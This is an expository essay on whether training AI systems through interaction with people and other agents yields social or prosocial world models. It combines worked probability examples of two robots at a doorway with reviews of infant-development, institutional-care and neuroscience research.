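# Building social and prosocial world models into AI through interaction with other agents

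## World models, and what makes one social or prosocial

A world model is an internal model that an agent, whether an animal, a robot or a program, uses to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. The idea is older than AI as a field. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry small "working models" of the world, which let them try out an action in their heads before taking it. Engineers now use the term for video generators, game-playing programs and robot controllers, and they disagree about what makes a world model good. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, notes that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its pictures look, while a researcher who trains agents asks whether it helps the agents do their task.

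Most of these models describe a world of physical objects. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) find in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* that when models of the physical world include other agents at all, they often treat those agents as simple reactive entities. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) argue in *Shared worlds, shared minds* that social organisms, by contrast, include others in their world models from the outset, and that AI systems trained alongside people and other AIs might do the same. They call the resulting models "inherently prosocial". The phrase covers both predicting what others will do and giving weight to their welfare, though a system could do one without the other.

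### From one agent to several

A world model needs at least two parts, which Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) identify in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* as latent states and a transition model that depends on the agent's actions. Latent states are facts about the environment that the agent cannot observe directly. The transition model, written P(s′|s,a), gives the probability that the world will be in state s′ next if it is in state s now and the agent takes action a.

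The agent can't observe the state directly, so it works from a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. After each observation, the agent revises the belief by Bayes' rule. It gives more probability to states that were likely given the old belief and the last action, and that would make the latest observation likely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) puts this cycle at the centre of its account.

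An agent need not keep its world model in a separate component. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals has the transition probabilities encoded in its behaviour, and they gave a procedure for reading them out. The estimate P̂ recovered this way has a bounded error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((k − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

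Here k is the number of sub-goals the agent can string together, and δ is the fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible one. If an agent handles chains of 100 sub-goals at 90% of the best possible success rate, and the true probability of some event is 0.7, the agent's behaviour encodes that probability to within about 0.07. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that the transition probabilities never change. Both assumptions are harder to satisfy when the environment includes other agents, because their intentions are hidden and their habits change.

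The standard setting for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each agent picks an action, usually at the same time as the others, and the next state depends on the current state and all of their actions: P(s′|s,a1,...,an). Each agent has its own reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes how agents learn in this setting. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for picking actions) to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in the same environment, often in self-play, where an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself.

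An agent in a Markov game can still get by with a one-agent model. It only has to fold the other's behaviour into the environment. With two agents the folded model is

P̄(s′|s,a1) = Σ π2(a2|s) × P(s′|s,a1,a2)

where π2(a2|s) is the probability that the second agent picks a2 in state s, and the sum runs over all of its possible actions. This is an individualistic world model. It has no separate representation of other agents, and their behaviour appears in it only as part of the environment, much like weather.

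A social world model keeps the two factors on the right separate. It represents other agents' beliefs, goals or policies and uses them to predict what happens next. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) build such models for language models and write the prediction as two steps, first the others' actions given the state, then the next state given everybody's actions. In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review of the field, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that a physical model tracks what the world is like, while a social one must also infer what others think it is like and what they want.

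### Two robots at a doorway

Doorways are a standard problem in robotics. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) groups them with hallways and corridor intersections. In these tight places, robots compete for space with each other and with people, and ordinary navigation methods do badly.

Suppose a robot meets another robot coming the opposite way at a doorway that fits only one at a time. The other robot is either hurried and goes forward 90% of the time, or patient and goes forward 10% of the time. Based on past experience, the probability that it is hurried is 0.25 and the probability that it is patient is 0.75.

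An individualistic model averages over the two kinds of robot. It predicts that the other robot will go with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, which leaves a 0.7 chance that the way is clear. The first robot then sees the other step forward once. Hurried robots account for 0.225 of the 0.3 chance of a forward step, so a social model raises the probability that the other robot is hurried from 0.25 to 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75. The probability that it will go again is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the social model gives a 0.3 chance of a clear way, while the individualistic model still gives 0.7.

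If the other robot had held back instead, the probability of "hurried" would have dropped to about 0.04 and the chance of a clear way would have risen to 0.87. The average of 0.3 and 0.87, weighted by how often each case occurs, is again 0.7. The individualistic model is therefore correct on average over many encounters but inaccurate in nearly every one.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, traces reasoning about types back to game theory in the 1960s and notes that its main attraction is speed, since a few observations are often enough to identify an agent's type. In the earlier example, a second forward step would put the probability of "hurried" at 0.96. The technique works only if the other agent's true type, or something close to it, is among the types considered.

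In the simulated corridors of *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025), robots that treated all the others as static obstacles deadlocked and had a success rate of 0%. Robots that took account of just one other robot at a time could get through. The comparison is harsh, since a static obstacle is a far cruder substitute for another robot than an average would be. The result supports having some model of how others move, but it is little evidence about whether that model needs to include goals or beliefs.

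A model can also be social without a labelled slot for "other agent". If the averaging model has a memory of recent moves and enough encounters to learn from, it will learn that a forward step tends to come before a blocked door. Its estimate after such a step will then be 0.3, the same as the social model's. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents this way on a repeated two-player game, giving them the history of play but not the opponent's identity. Agents trained against a wide range of fixed strategies adapted to their particular opponent within a single 100-round episode.

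Whether such a memory amounts to a social world model depends on what the robot has learned. If it has in effect learned that another robot is hurried, that knowledge should carry over when it meets the same robot at a lift, whereas a regularity about doorways would not. The formal literature allows for both. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) separates a model of the environment and a model of the agent from a model of the process they produce together, and suggests extending the scheme to agents other than the modeller.

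### When the other robot learns too

So far, the other robot's habits have not changed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that when this is the case, the environment follows fixed rules and single-agent learning methods suffice, even if the other agent acts partly at random. Difficulties arise when co-players (other agents in the same task, whether partners or opponents) are also learning.

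In the folding formula, P(s′|s,a1,a2) stays the same when the co-player learns, because the width of the door doesn't change, but π2 changes, and P̄ changes with it. If the first robot relies on its estimated 0.7 chance of a clear way and always goes, a co-player that learns from collisions will start to wait, and the true chance will rise towards 1. If the first robot learns to yield instead, the co-player will learn that pushing ahead works, and the chance will fall towards 0. A social model also goes out of date, but only in the part that describes the co-player. Its predictions about what happens when two robots enter at once remain accurate.

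*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the problem with repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors. One player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, and the first adjusts in turn, so neither ever faces an opponent with a fixed strategy. This is called non-stationarity, and Maisonhaute and colleagues also call it the moving-target problem. It always occurs in self-play, because the opponent changes whenever the agent does.

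Individualistic learning can still work. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, agents that ignore the issue may never converge on a stable policy, but they sometimes perform well enough in practice. The case for social models therefore depends on what they add to individualistic learning, and when they add it.

Even if no agent learned anything, social transitions would still be what Chu and colleagues call reflexive, meaning that what agents believe about the situation changes the situation. Each robot's guess about the other, for example, helps decide which one goes. Partly for this reason, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* proposes reserving the term "social world model" for bounded systems with clear participants and rules, such as a small team, rather than attempts to model whole societies.

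### Prediction, cooperation and the weight on others

A robot that puts the chance of a clear way at 0.3 still has to choose, and the choice depends on what it is after. A prosocial disposition is a stable tendency to give positive weight to others' welfare, including when it brings the agent no return. The simplest way to write it down is

u = own payoff + w × the other's payoff

An agent with w = 0 is selfish, one with w = 1 values the other's payoff as much as its own, and one with a negative w is spiteful. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses this linear form for learning agents, with separate weights on the agent's own reward and on the others' rewards. Dividing the second weight by the first gives w. The formula comes from psychology, where a person's social value orientation is the weight they put on other people's payoffs.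 *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes one way to measure it, in which a person makes 24 small choices about dividing money and the result is expressed as an angle. An angle of 45 degrees means equal weights, or w = 1.

A single weight w is enough to distinguish prediction from values, but it doesn't capture every social preference. Some people care more about inequality than about anyone's total. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes a well-known utility function for them, with one penalty for having less than others and another for having more.

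In the doorway example, a robot scores 1 for passing alone, −1 for a collision and 0 for waiting. Before any evidence has come in, the other robot goes with probability 0.3. If the first robot goes, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the other's is −0.3. If it waits, its score is 0 and the other's expected score is 0.3. If w is the weight the first robot gives to the other's score, waiting is better when 0.3w > 0.4 − 0.3w, that is, when w exceeds 2/3. Two robots that agree on every probability can therefore act differently, one going and the other waiting, because their values of w differ.

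More generally, if the other robot goes with probability p, the first robot waits when w > (1 − 2p) / 2p, where p comes from its prediction and w from its values.

| What the first robot has seen | Chance the other is hurried | Chance the way is clear | Own expected payoff from going | The robot waits if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 | w > 0.67 |
| The other stepped forward once | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.40 | w is zero or more |
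| The other held back once | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.74 | w > 2.9 |

The middle row shows why it is hard to judge a machine by its manners. After one forward step, even a perfectly selfish robot gives way, because going would lose it 0.4 on average. It would look courteous to an onlooker, but it gives way only because of the value of p.

Good intentions can also fail to produce cooperation, in the sense of behaviour that yields joint benefit whatever its motive. If two robots with w = 1 meet at the door and each uses the table, both wait. Each has now seen the other hold back, so both go, and they collide. One hold and one step cancel out, which returns both robots to the first row, and the cycle repeats. Selfish robots go through the same cycle, starting with the collision. Each robot's model includes only hurried and patient agents, so it leaves out the type the robot actually faces, which is an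 agent reasoning about it in turn.

The best-known setting for studying cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each instead of 3. A social dilemma is any situation with this structure, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. If a player adds w times the other's payoff to its own, cooperating becomes the better choice against either move when w is above 2/3.

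Selfish players can also cooperate if the game repeats. If a player expects the other to respond to a defection by defecting from then on, defecting would gain them 2 once and lose them 2 in every later round. This cooperation requires foresight but no goodwill, and it lasts as long as the threat of retaliation does.

An agent can also use the same foresight to exploit others. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Weis and colleagues took an agent that had learned to adapt to its opponents, froze it, and trained a new agent against it alone. As the new agent got better at social prediction, it learned to extort the frozen one. It used the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms, and took the larger share of the reward.

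Builders have long been able to change either an agent's reward or its world model. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) changed the reward by adding others' payoffs to the agent's own, and contrasted this with work that changes the agent's model of its environment to include the fact that others learn. It also warned that prosociality can leave a prosocial agent worse off in some games.

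That is the problem with calling a social world model "inherently prosocial". In people, social understanding and prosociality may well occur together, and social value orientation predicts both cooperation in social dilemmas and giving to charity. But a machine can estimate p well even when w is zero or negative.

The question is whether training AI systems among other agents gives them world models that properly represent others, and whether it also gives them a positive w that persists when they have nothing to gain. The biological argument suggests it might, so the first step is to assess that argument. Builders then have to decide whether to start from an untrained network or from a language model that has already learned from human text, which partners to train with, and what to reward. They also have to decide how much of the other agents, and of the system itself, the world model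 should represent, and what part people should play in the training. Finally, someone has to work out why the trained system behaves as it does, for example why a robot waits politely by a door.

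## The argument from social organisms and the evidence for it

The argument for training AI systems among others begins with how animals, and people above all, come to know the world. Pezzulo and colleagues make it in running prose in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, but it breaks down into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisms learn their world models by acting as well as by observing.
2. Human learning takes place in interaction with other people from early life.
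3. People's social knowledge is therefore integrated into their world models from the outset. They do not add it later to a model of a world without others.
4. AI systems that learn at least partly in social settings, through continuing interaction with people, may therefore develop representations that align with human ones from the outset.

Organisms can learn things by acting that they can't learn by watching. Someone who has only seen open umbrellas and wet streets together might conclude that umbrellas make streets wet, but opening one on a dry day would show that they don't. In the earlier paper *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that organisms constantly test their models through such interventions, and that genuine understanding requires this testing. *Shared worlds, shared minds* extends the point to every timescale. An action, such as an eye movement, typically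 comes before each sensation, a child chooses what to try next, and over generations groups reshape the surroundings in which their children will learn.

The paper's example for the second premise is football. A player needs to know about balls and grass, but also has to learn to pass where others are ready to receive the ball. Learners have to calibrate their models against other people's minds as well as the physical world, which constrains everybody alike.

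The third premise may be a claim about timing, that infants start to acquire social knowledge as early as they acquire any knowledge. It may also be a claim about architecture, that social and physical knowledge are inseparable parts of a single model. Pezzulo and colleagues appear to intend both, since they write that social knowledge is "deeply integrated from the outset". Much of the evidence supports the claim about timing but has little bearing on the claim about architecture.

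They call the world models of social organisms "prosocial" because direct engagement with other agents shaped them. The word describes a model's origin, so it would also apply to a confidence trickster's model of other people, which came from direct engagement too. Nothing in the argument's four steps produces a positive w, the weight that an agent puts on another's payoff. Even the conclusion is only that a machine would represent the world, including its moral and social norms, much as people do, and a machine could know a norm and still break it.

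### Three routes for machines

Pezzulo and colleagues compare the social route with two alternatives. The first is to continue with passive training, in which a system learns from data that people have selected, and extend it from text and images to video, sound and a robot's sense of its own position. This works, it can pool data from robots with different bodies, and for many jobs, such as cleaning a house, it may not matter whether the machine understands anything. They accept that a large and varied enough dataset might make it unnecessary for the system to learn from its own actions. But they worry that human data will limit what the system can discover. They also suspect that it will cope badly with noise and ambiguity, in which case people may have to redesign homes, factories and roads to suit the machines.

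A system could instead learn by acting on its physical surroundings. This would give it a practically endless supply of data, and it might find solutions that no person has thought of. But this kind of learning is slow and expensive, robots wear out, and methods that do well in games with clear scores are hard to apply where there are no such scores. People would also have fewer chances to oversee what the system learned, and might not be able to follow its reasoning.

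On the third route, the system learns with people, rather than getting all its data from them or finding everything out alone. Pezzulo and colleagues hope that such a system would share people's common sense and norms, and communicate better because it had learned to do so during joint activities. They accept that it might lack some superhuman abilities as a result. They also concede that learning through social interaction is "still largely unexplored", and that nobody has yet established whether it is feasible or effective.

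They introduce this route as learning "in collaboration with other AIs and humans", but the section that develops it and the hypothesis at the end are both about people. This difference matters for multi-agent training. Practice with other AI systems may teach a machine to deal with agents whose intentions it can't see, but there is no obvious reason it would settle on human norms unless its partners already follow them.

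The routes also overlap in practice. By July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues had described a common pipeline for robots in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. It starts with a long passive stage, usually dominated by text, and a much shorter stage of interaction with the environment or with people may follow. Children reverse this order, acting and interacting for a year or so before they say much.

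### How early interaction begins

The best evidence for the second premise comes from what infants do before they can talk. The linguist Stephen Levinson calls the non-linguistic abilities that make conversation possible the "interaction engine". In *The interaction engine* (2022), he lists turn-taking, replies that depend on what came before, and signals that combine several channels, such as voice and gesture. The most demanding ability is modelling what the other person thinks, including what they think you intend. If a man rubs his chin to tell a friend that she has egg on hers, she has to work out what he wants her to think.

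Even ordinary conversation requires prediction. *Early developmental changes in the timing of turn-taking* (2015) cites a comparison of ten languages in which the most common gap between turns was 0 to 200 milliseconds. A speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds to plan a short reply. People must therefore start planning while the other person is still talking, and predict when that person will stop.

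Children take years to master turn-taking. *Human turn-taking development* (2025) reports one proposal that they reach adult-like skill at around age six, which no later publication has corroborated. Some of the groundwork is in place by birth. Newborns prefer their mother's voice and the rhythm and melody of their native language, which suggests that they began learning about one particular person in the womb, before they had ever reached for an object.

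The ManyBabies consortium, which repeats well-known infant experiments in many laboratories at once, has also tested whether infants prefer the sing-song voice that adults use with babies. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that infants in the 67 participating laboratories preferred this speech overall, although the strength of the preference varied enormously. It was stronger in infants growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings, so experience had evidently shaped the preference within the first months or years of life.

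Parts of the interaction engine seem to be older than our species. *Hallmarks of social action in the vocal turn-taking of wild common marmosets* (2026) looks for turn-taking in marmoset calls, and *Turn-taking in grooming interactions of sooty mangabeys (Cercocebus atys) in the wild* (2026) looks for it in grooming. Both start from Levinson's proposal that language built on existing abilities.

The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that other apes can often tell what another individual sees or wants, but that shared intentionality sets human children apart. This is the capacity to form a goal or a focus of attention that both parties know they share. It begins to appear towards the end of the first year, when a baby points at a dog and checks that the adult is looking too. Tomasello's account supports the second premise for humans, but if he is right, a species can also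 have a fairly good social world model and make little use of it for cooperation.

### Children raised in institutions

To show that infants need early interaction, and don't merely engage in it, researchers would have to compare children who had plenty of it with children who had little. Deliberately depriving children of interaction would be unethical. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project came as close to this experiment as is ethical by starting with children who were already deprived and giving some of them a better home.

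The study began in April 2001, when many young children in Romania still lived in institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children, with an average age of 22 months, from six institutions in Bucharest. They excluded children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or unusually small or large heads. They then drew names from a hat to assign half of the children to foster families, whom they had found and trained, and half to the usual care. Another 72 children of the same age, who lived with their own families, served as a comparison.

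The trial randomly assigned which institutionalised children went to a family, so later differences between the two groups are unlikely to come from differences that existed before the trial. Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. *Is there evidence of a causal link between childhood maltreatment* describes one such study, the English-Romanian Adoption Study, which followed 165 adoptees who had spent between 1 and 43 months in Romanian institutions, alongside 52 adoptees from the UK. In that study, families or officials may have picked healthier children for earlier adoption.

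The Bucharest team never stopped children from leaving the institutions, and many did. By about age 12, the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. The researchers still analysed children by the group they had been randomly assigned to. This tends to understate the benefit of foster care, as *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* points out, because some of the "usual care" group had found families too.

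Even so, differences lasted for years. At 12, the electrical brain activity of children placed in foster care had become more like that of children who had never lived in an institution. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (2024) reports that foster care had reduced irritability at 16. The work on associative learning links early deprivation to difficulty in learning which events go together, and links that difficulty to later depression and social problems. Some of the sample dropped out over time. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* includes 89 of the original 136, at an average age of almost 19.

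The trial gives good evidence that early care affects how children develop, including how they learn about nonsocial things, which fits the second premise well. The trial can't isolate the effect of social interaction, because a foster family also provides more talk, toys, variety and affection than an institution. It also didn't test whether a child's knowledge of people and of objects belongs to one model.

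The argument from social organisms is also hard to apply to machines. Human infants are harmed by the absence of a caregiver because evolution shaped them to expect one. An artificial network has no such expectation, so we cannot infer from the harm isolation does to children what a machine would gain from interacting with other agents.

### Separate systems, or learned ones

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's account of infancy fits the timing claim but contradicts the architectural one. She holds that babies have several distinct systems of "core knowledge". *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (2024) lists their domains as physics, psychology, number and space. Babies expect objects to be solid and to keep existing when out of sight, and they expect agents to pursue goals efficiently. According to *Cortical Activation to Social and Mechanical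 Stimuli in the Infant Brain* (2021), infants might tell agents from objects by how they move, treating something as social if it starts moving by itself and heads for a goal, and as a mere object if it moves only when pushed.

Spelke also distinguishes agents, who act on things, from social beings, who engage with one another, and she argues that infants take most of their first year to see people as both. If so, infants have social knowledge from the beginning but keep it separate from their knowledge of objects. The separation isn't complete, since babies expect agents to be as solid as objects, but this is still very different from a single model that is social throughout.

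Cecilia Heyes, also a psychologist, would deny that rich social knowledge is there from the outset. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, she argues that imitation and the ability to reason about other minds are largely cultural products, which children learn from the people around them much as they learn to read. She thinks children inherit something more modest: a friendlier temperament than other apes have, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and powerful general-purpose learning. Heyes would accept the second premise, because her account depends on children spending their early years interacting with others.

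Heyes's criticism is more damaging than Spelke's to the account of organisms in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, but it may be more helpful to the paper's conclusion about machines. If Heyes is right that general learning and the right company are enough to produce an understanding of other minds, a machine with general learning might acquire one in the same way. If Spelke is right, evolution provided part of that understanding in advance, and an engineer may have to build that part in or find a substitute for it.

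### Do babies prefer those who help?

Neither Spelke's systems nor Heyes's gadgets would, on their own, make a child kind. The strongest claim that social life is morally biased from the start rests on experiments with puppets. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character trying and failing to climb a hill. A second character pushed the climber up, and a third pushed it down. When the infants were then offered the second and third characters, most reached for the one that had helped.

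ManyBabies repeated the experiment with 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) includes data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control condition, where characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. The margin of error in the social condition is around five or six percentage points, so the study could have missed a slight preference but not a large one.

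Other experiments still find that infants prefer helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) used a different scene, in which a bear drops its ball and one rabbit gives it back while another runs off with it. The study tested 24 infants over video calls. When both rabbits appeared together at the end, 22 of the infants looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds compared with 6.6 for the other rabbit. The paper also cites meta-analyses that include the failed replications and still find an overall preference for prosocial characters.

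Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested even younger babies, five days old, in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. They played two looping videos side by side, one prosocial and one antisocial. In three experiments, newborns looked longer at one character approaching another than at one avoiding another, and longer at helping than at hindering. The difference disappeared when the events were not socially interactive.

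These results are hard to reconcile, and rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the conflict, because Hamlin is an author of the replication and of both newer studies. McMillan and colleagues say they can't tell whether the null result reflects infants' actual preferences, the hill scene, or something else, such as an effect of the COVID-19 pandemic. They also warn that a long look may indicate preference, surprise, interest or confusion, and this warning applies to the positive results too. At present the hill experiment does not support an early preference for helpers, and the evidence for one comes mainly from other scenes and from measures of looking.

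Woo and colleagues also found a limit on how infants use this information. In further experiments, a rabbit acted one way four times and the opposite way once. An observer who, like the robot at the doorway, considered only two types of character might assume that helpers help 90% of the time and hinderers 10% of the time. Each helpful act would then multiply the odds of "helper" by 9, and each unhelpful act would divide them by 9. Four acts of one kind and one of the other would shift the odds by a factor of 9³, or 729, towards the type that matches the majority, whatever the order. Infants did much worse. When the exception came last, they favoured the more helpful rabbit in one planned analysis but no others. When it came first, they showed no preference.

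Even if later studies establish the preference, a baby who reaches for a helper may not care about the climber. An entirely selfish agent, with w = 0, would also choose a helpful character over an obstructive one if it expected to deal with the character it chose. *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions* (2024) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, infants used imitation to infer who had a relationship with whom, but did not expect an imitator to be kind to a newcomer. They seemed to be reasoning about relationships, without assuming that imitators were generally nice.

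Helping someone is better evidence of a positive w than choosing a helper. *Why help others?* (2023) reviews studies in which toddlers who could barely talk opened a cupboard for an adult who was struggling with the door. In another study, children aged two and a half chose between a lever that rewarded only themselves and a lever that also rewarded another child. Most chose to reward both, whether or not the other child had done the same for them. If both levers gave the chooser the same reward, any w above zero is enough to explain the choice, so the study doesn't show how much a toddler would give up for someone else.

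### Old circuits and social knowledge

The 2026 paper on grounded world models, by a largely different team around Pezzulo, describes five kinds of neural circuit: those for navigation, handling objects, exploration, regulating the body, and telling one's own effects from outside events. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that early systems for prediction and control form a scaffold for higher abilities, including understanding other minds. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, in which social knowledge is "not built on top of pre-existing, non-social representations".

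Their most striking example involves the brain's navigation system. Grid cells, in a region called the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of a set of places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Brain scanners can't pick out individual grid cells in people, so researchers look for a side effect of the hexagons. As a person moves through a space, activity in the region rises and falls with the direction of travel, and repeats every 60 degrees:

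signal ∝ cos(6(θ − φ))

Here θ is the direction of travel and φ is the orientation of the person's grid. The signal peaks when the two match, falls to its lowest point 30 degrees away, and peaks again at 60.

In 2021 Park and colleagues looked for this pattern in a social space. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* (2024) describes the task, in which participants learned how competent and how popular a set of supposed entrepreneurs were, and later chose suitable partners among them in a scanner. Each entrepreneur can be plotted as a point, with competence on one axis and popularity on the other, and the line between any two points has a direction, θ. If φ is 0, comparing two people who differ only in competence (θ = 0°) should give a strong signal, and comparing two who differ only in popularity (θ = 90°) should give a weak one. Activity in the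 entorhinal cortex showed the six-fold pattern.

*Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024) reports similar codes in a later experiment, but they may not extend to more complex cases. *Causal role of a neural system* (2023) used a three-dimensional social hierarchy, and a whole-brain search found no three-dimensional map of it.

Park's result is good evidence that adults can use a navigation-like code for facts about people, but weaker evidence about the origins of social understanding. Researchers have found the same kind of code for smells, pictures and the value of gambles, so it may be a general way of organising anything that varies along two continuous dimensions. The participants were adults, and the experiment reduced each person they learned about to two scores. It involved little of what makes other agents hard to predict, such as hidden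 intentions that change in response to one's own.

Other findings suggest that the brain has both general and specialised mechanisms for processing social information. According to *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates*, the amygdala and the front of the hippocampus become active specifically when people learn about social ranks, while the back of the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex handle both social and non-social hierarchies. *Lacking social support is associated with structural divergences* notes that some hippocampal neurons in rodents and bats represent another animal's location. In people, grid-like signals track another person walking through a space, although *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space* (2023) leaves open whether this is specifically related to social processing.

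Pezzulo's two positions are compatible if they describe different things. "Reuse" is mainly a claim about circuits and their evolutionary history. Navigation circuits evolved long before humans used them to compare other people. "Integrated from the outset" is a claim about what an individual learns with those circuits. A baby uses them around people from birth, so they can acquire social content as early as any other kind.

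The brain's navigation system even suggests that neither physical nor social knowledge has to come first. Pezzulo and colleagues cite evidence that grid-cell activity appears before an animal has any experience of navigating. The circuit seems to start with an internal structure that experience later links to the world. That structure is not itself knowledge of either kind, and in principle it could support both from the beginning.

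The reconciliation works less well for the motor system. On the 2026 account, people understand others partly by running their own motor system offline. To work out why someone is reaching for a cup, you simulate reaching for it yourself. This requires you to already have a working model of your own actions, which you then extend to the other person. If so, part of social knowledge rests on something non-social, within one lifetime as well as over evolution.

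By contrast, a third paper from 2026, *A predictive processing framework for joint action and communication* (Pezzulo, Knoblich and colleagues), proposes that people who act together use "agent-neutral" models, which predict the outcome of the joint effort regardless of who does what. Earlier theories gave each person one model for their own actions and another for their partner's. Under the new proposal, two people carrying a table predict whether it will stay level, use words and movements to align their predictions, and swap roles when that helps. At a doorway, a robot with such a model would predict "one goes through, then the other" without specifying who goes first.

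If people do learn this way, they never have a purely individual model to extend, at least for joint activities. An agent-neutral model doesn't quite fit the definitions used so far. It isn't individualistic, because it doesn't treat the partner as part of the environment, but it need not represent the partner's beliefs or goals either. This account is presented as a framework, with new experiments proposed to test it, so we can't yet use it to decide between integration and reuse.

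The evidence favours a weaker version of the third premise than the one in *Shared worlds, shared minds*. Infants engage with people from birth, and what they learn from them shapes their development broadly. But there is little evidence that infants' social and physical knowledge form one inseparable model, and fair evidence of partly separate systems that draw on shared and often older mechanisms. The weaker version restricts builders less, because it does not rule out giving a robot a working model of space and of its own body first, as long as social experience can still reshape that model.

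### From organisms to machines

Even if every claim about organisms were true, the conclusion about AI would not follow directly. People acquire shared world models through interaction, so learning them this way is possible, but other methods might also work, and a machine that learned through interaction might not develop the same models.

Biology often reaches one result by several means. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe how newts build the tubes in their kidneys. Normally, eight to ten cells join to form the wall of a tube. When experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends around on itself and leaves the same hole in the middle. Engineers may likewise find another way to make a world model that people can share.

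The biological argument has become more tentative on this question. *Generating meaning* held that acting on the world is essential to genuine understanding. About three years later, Pezzulo and colleagues, including some who had worked on that paper, wrote that it is unclear which features of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution. They accept that active and passive learning might produce similar representations in some domains, such as space. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also suggests that how an agent learns may matter less, since it ties an agent's world model to the range of goals the agent can reach, however it was trained. But the theorem's assumptions are hard to satisfy when the agent's environment includes other people.

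A better argument for the social route than imitation of nature is that interaction lets a machine find out how people react to different answers. Passive data records what people said and did, but much less of what would have happened if someone had answered differently. In an exchange, the machine can misread a request, see the other person frown, and ask again. This advantage doesn't depend on how evolution proceeded or on whether infants have one core system or six, so most of the objections to the third premise don't affect it. How much it is worth compared with what a language model has already learned from text is an empirical question.

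The analogy is weakest where it takes for granted what people have in common before they interact. Two people who work out a shared understanding already have similar bodies, needs and childhoods. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves say that we trust others, despite not knowing how they work inside, because we share experience, goals and social context with them. Interaction therefore has to close only a small gap between people. A machine would start with much less in common with us, and it might learn to keep a conversation running smoothly while its picture of the world remained quite different from ours. The 2025 paper describes this danger in chatbots, whose fluent language can create an illusion of common ground.

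It also matters which agents a machine comes to share its model with. In *Small steps for mankind*, Kastel, Hesp, Friston and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 agents who talked in pairs and adjusted their beliefs to one another. Forty-nine began with roughly the same idea, which some held firmly and others sceptically, and one began with an idea that contradicted it. The agents could choose whom to talk to, and they tended to seek out those who would confirm their existing beliefs, though uncertainty about the others also drew them towards strangers.

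Conversation brought agents' beliefs closer together, but the population split into groups that maintained their beliefs by talking mostly among themselves. The outcome depended heavily on settings such as how much attention agents paid to what others expressed. The simulation shows that learning through interaction can produce several sets of shared beliefs instead of one, although a simulation built on these assumptions can't show that AI systems would do the same. AI systems trained mostly with each other might agree closely among themselves but only loosely with people.

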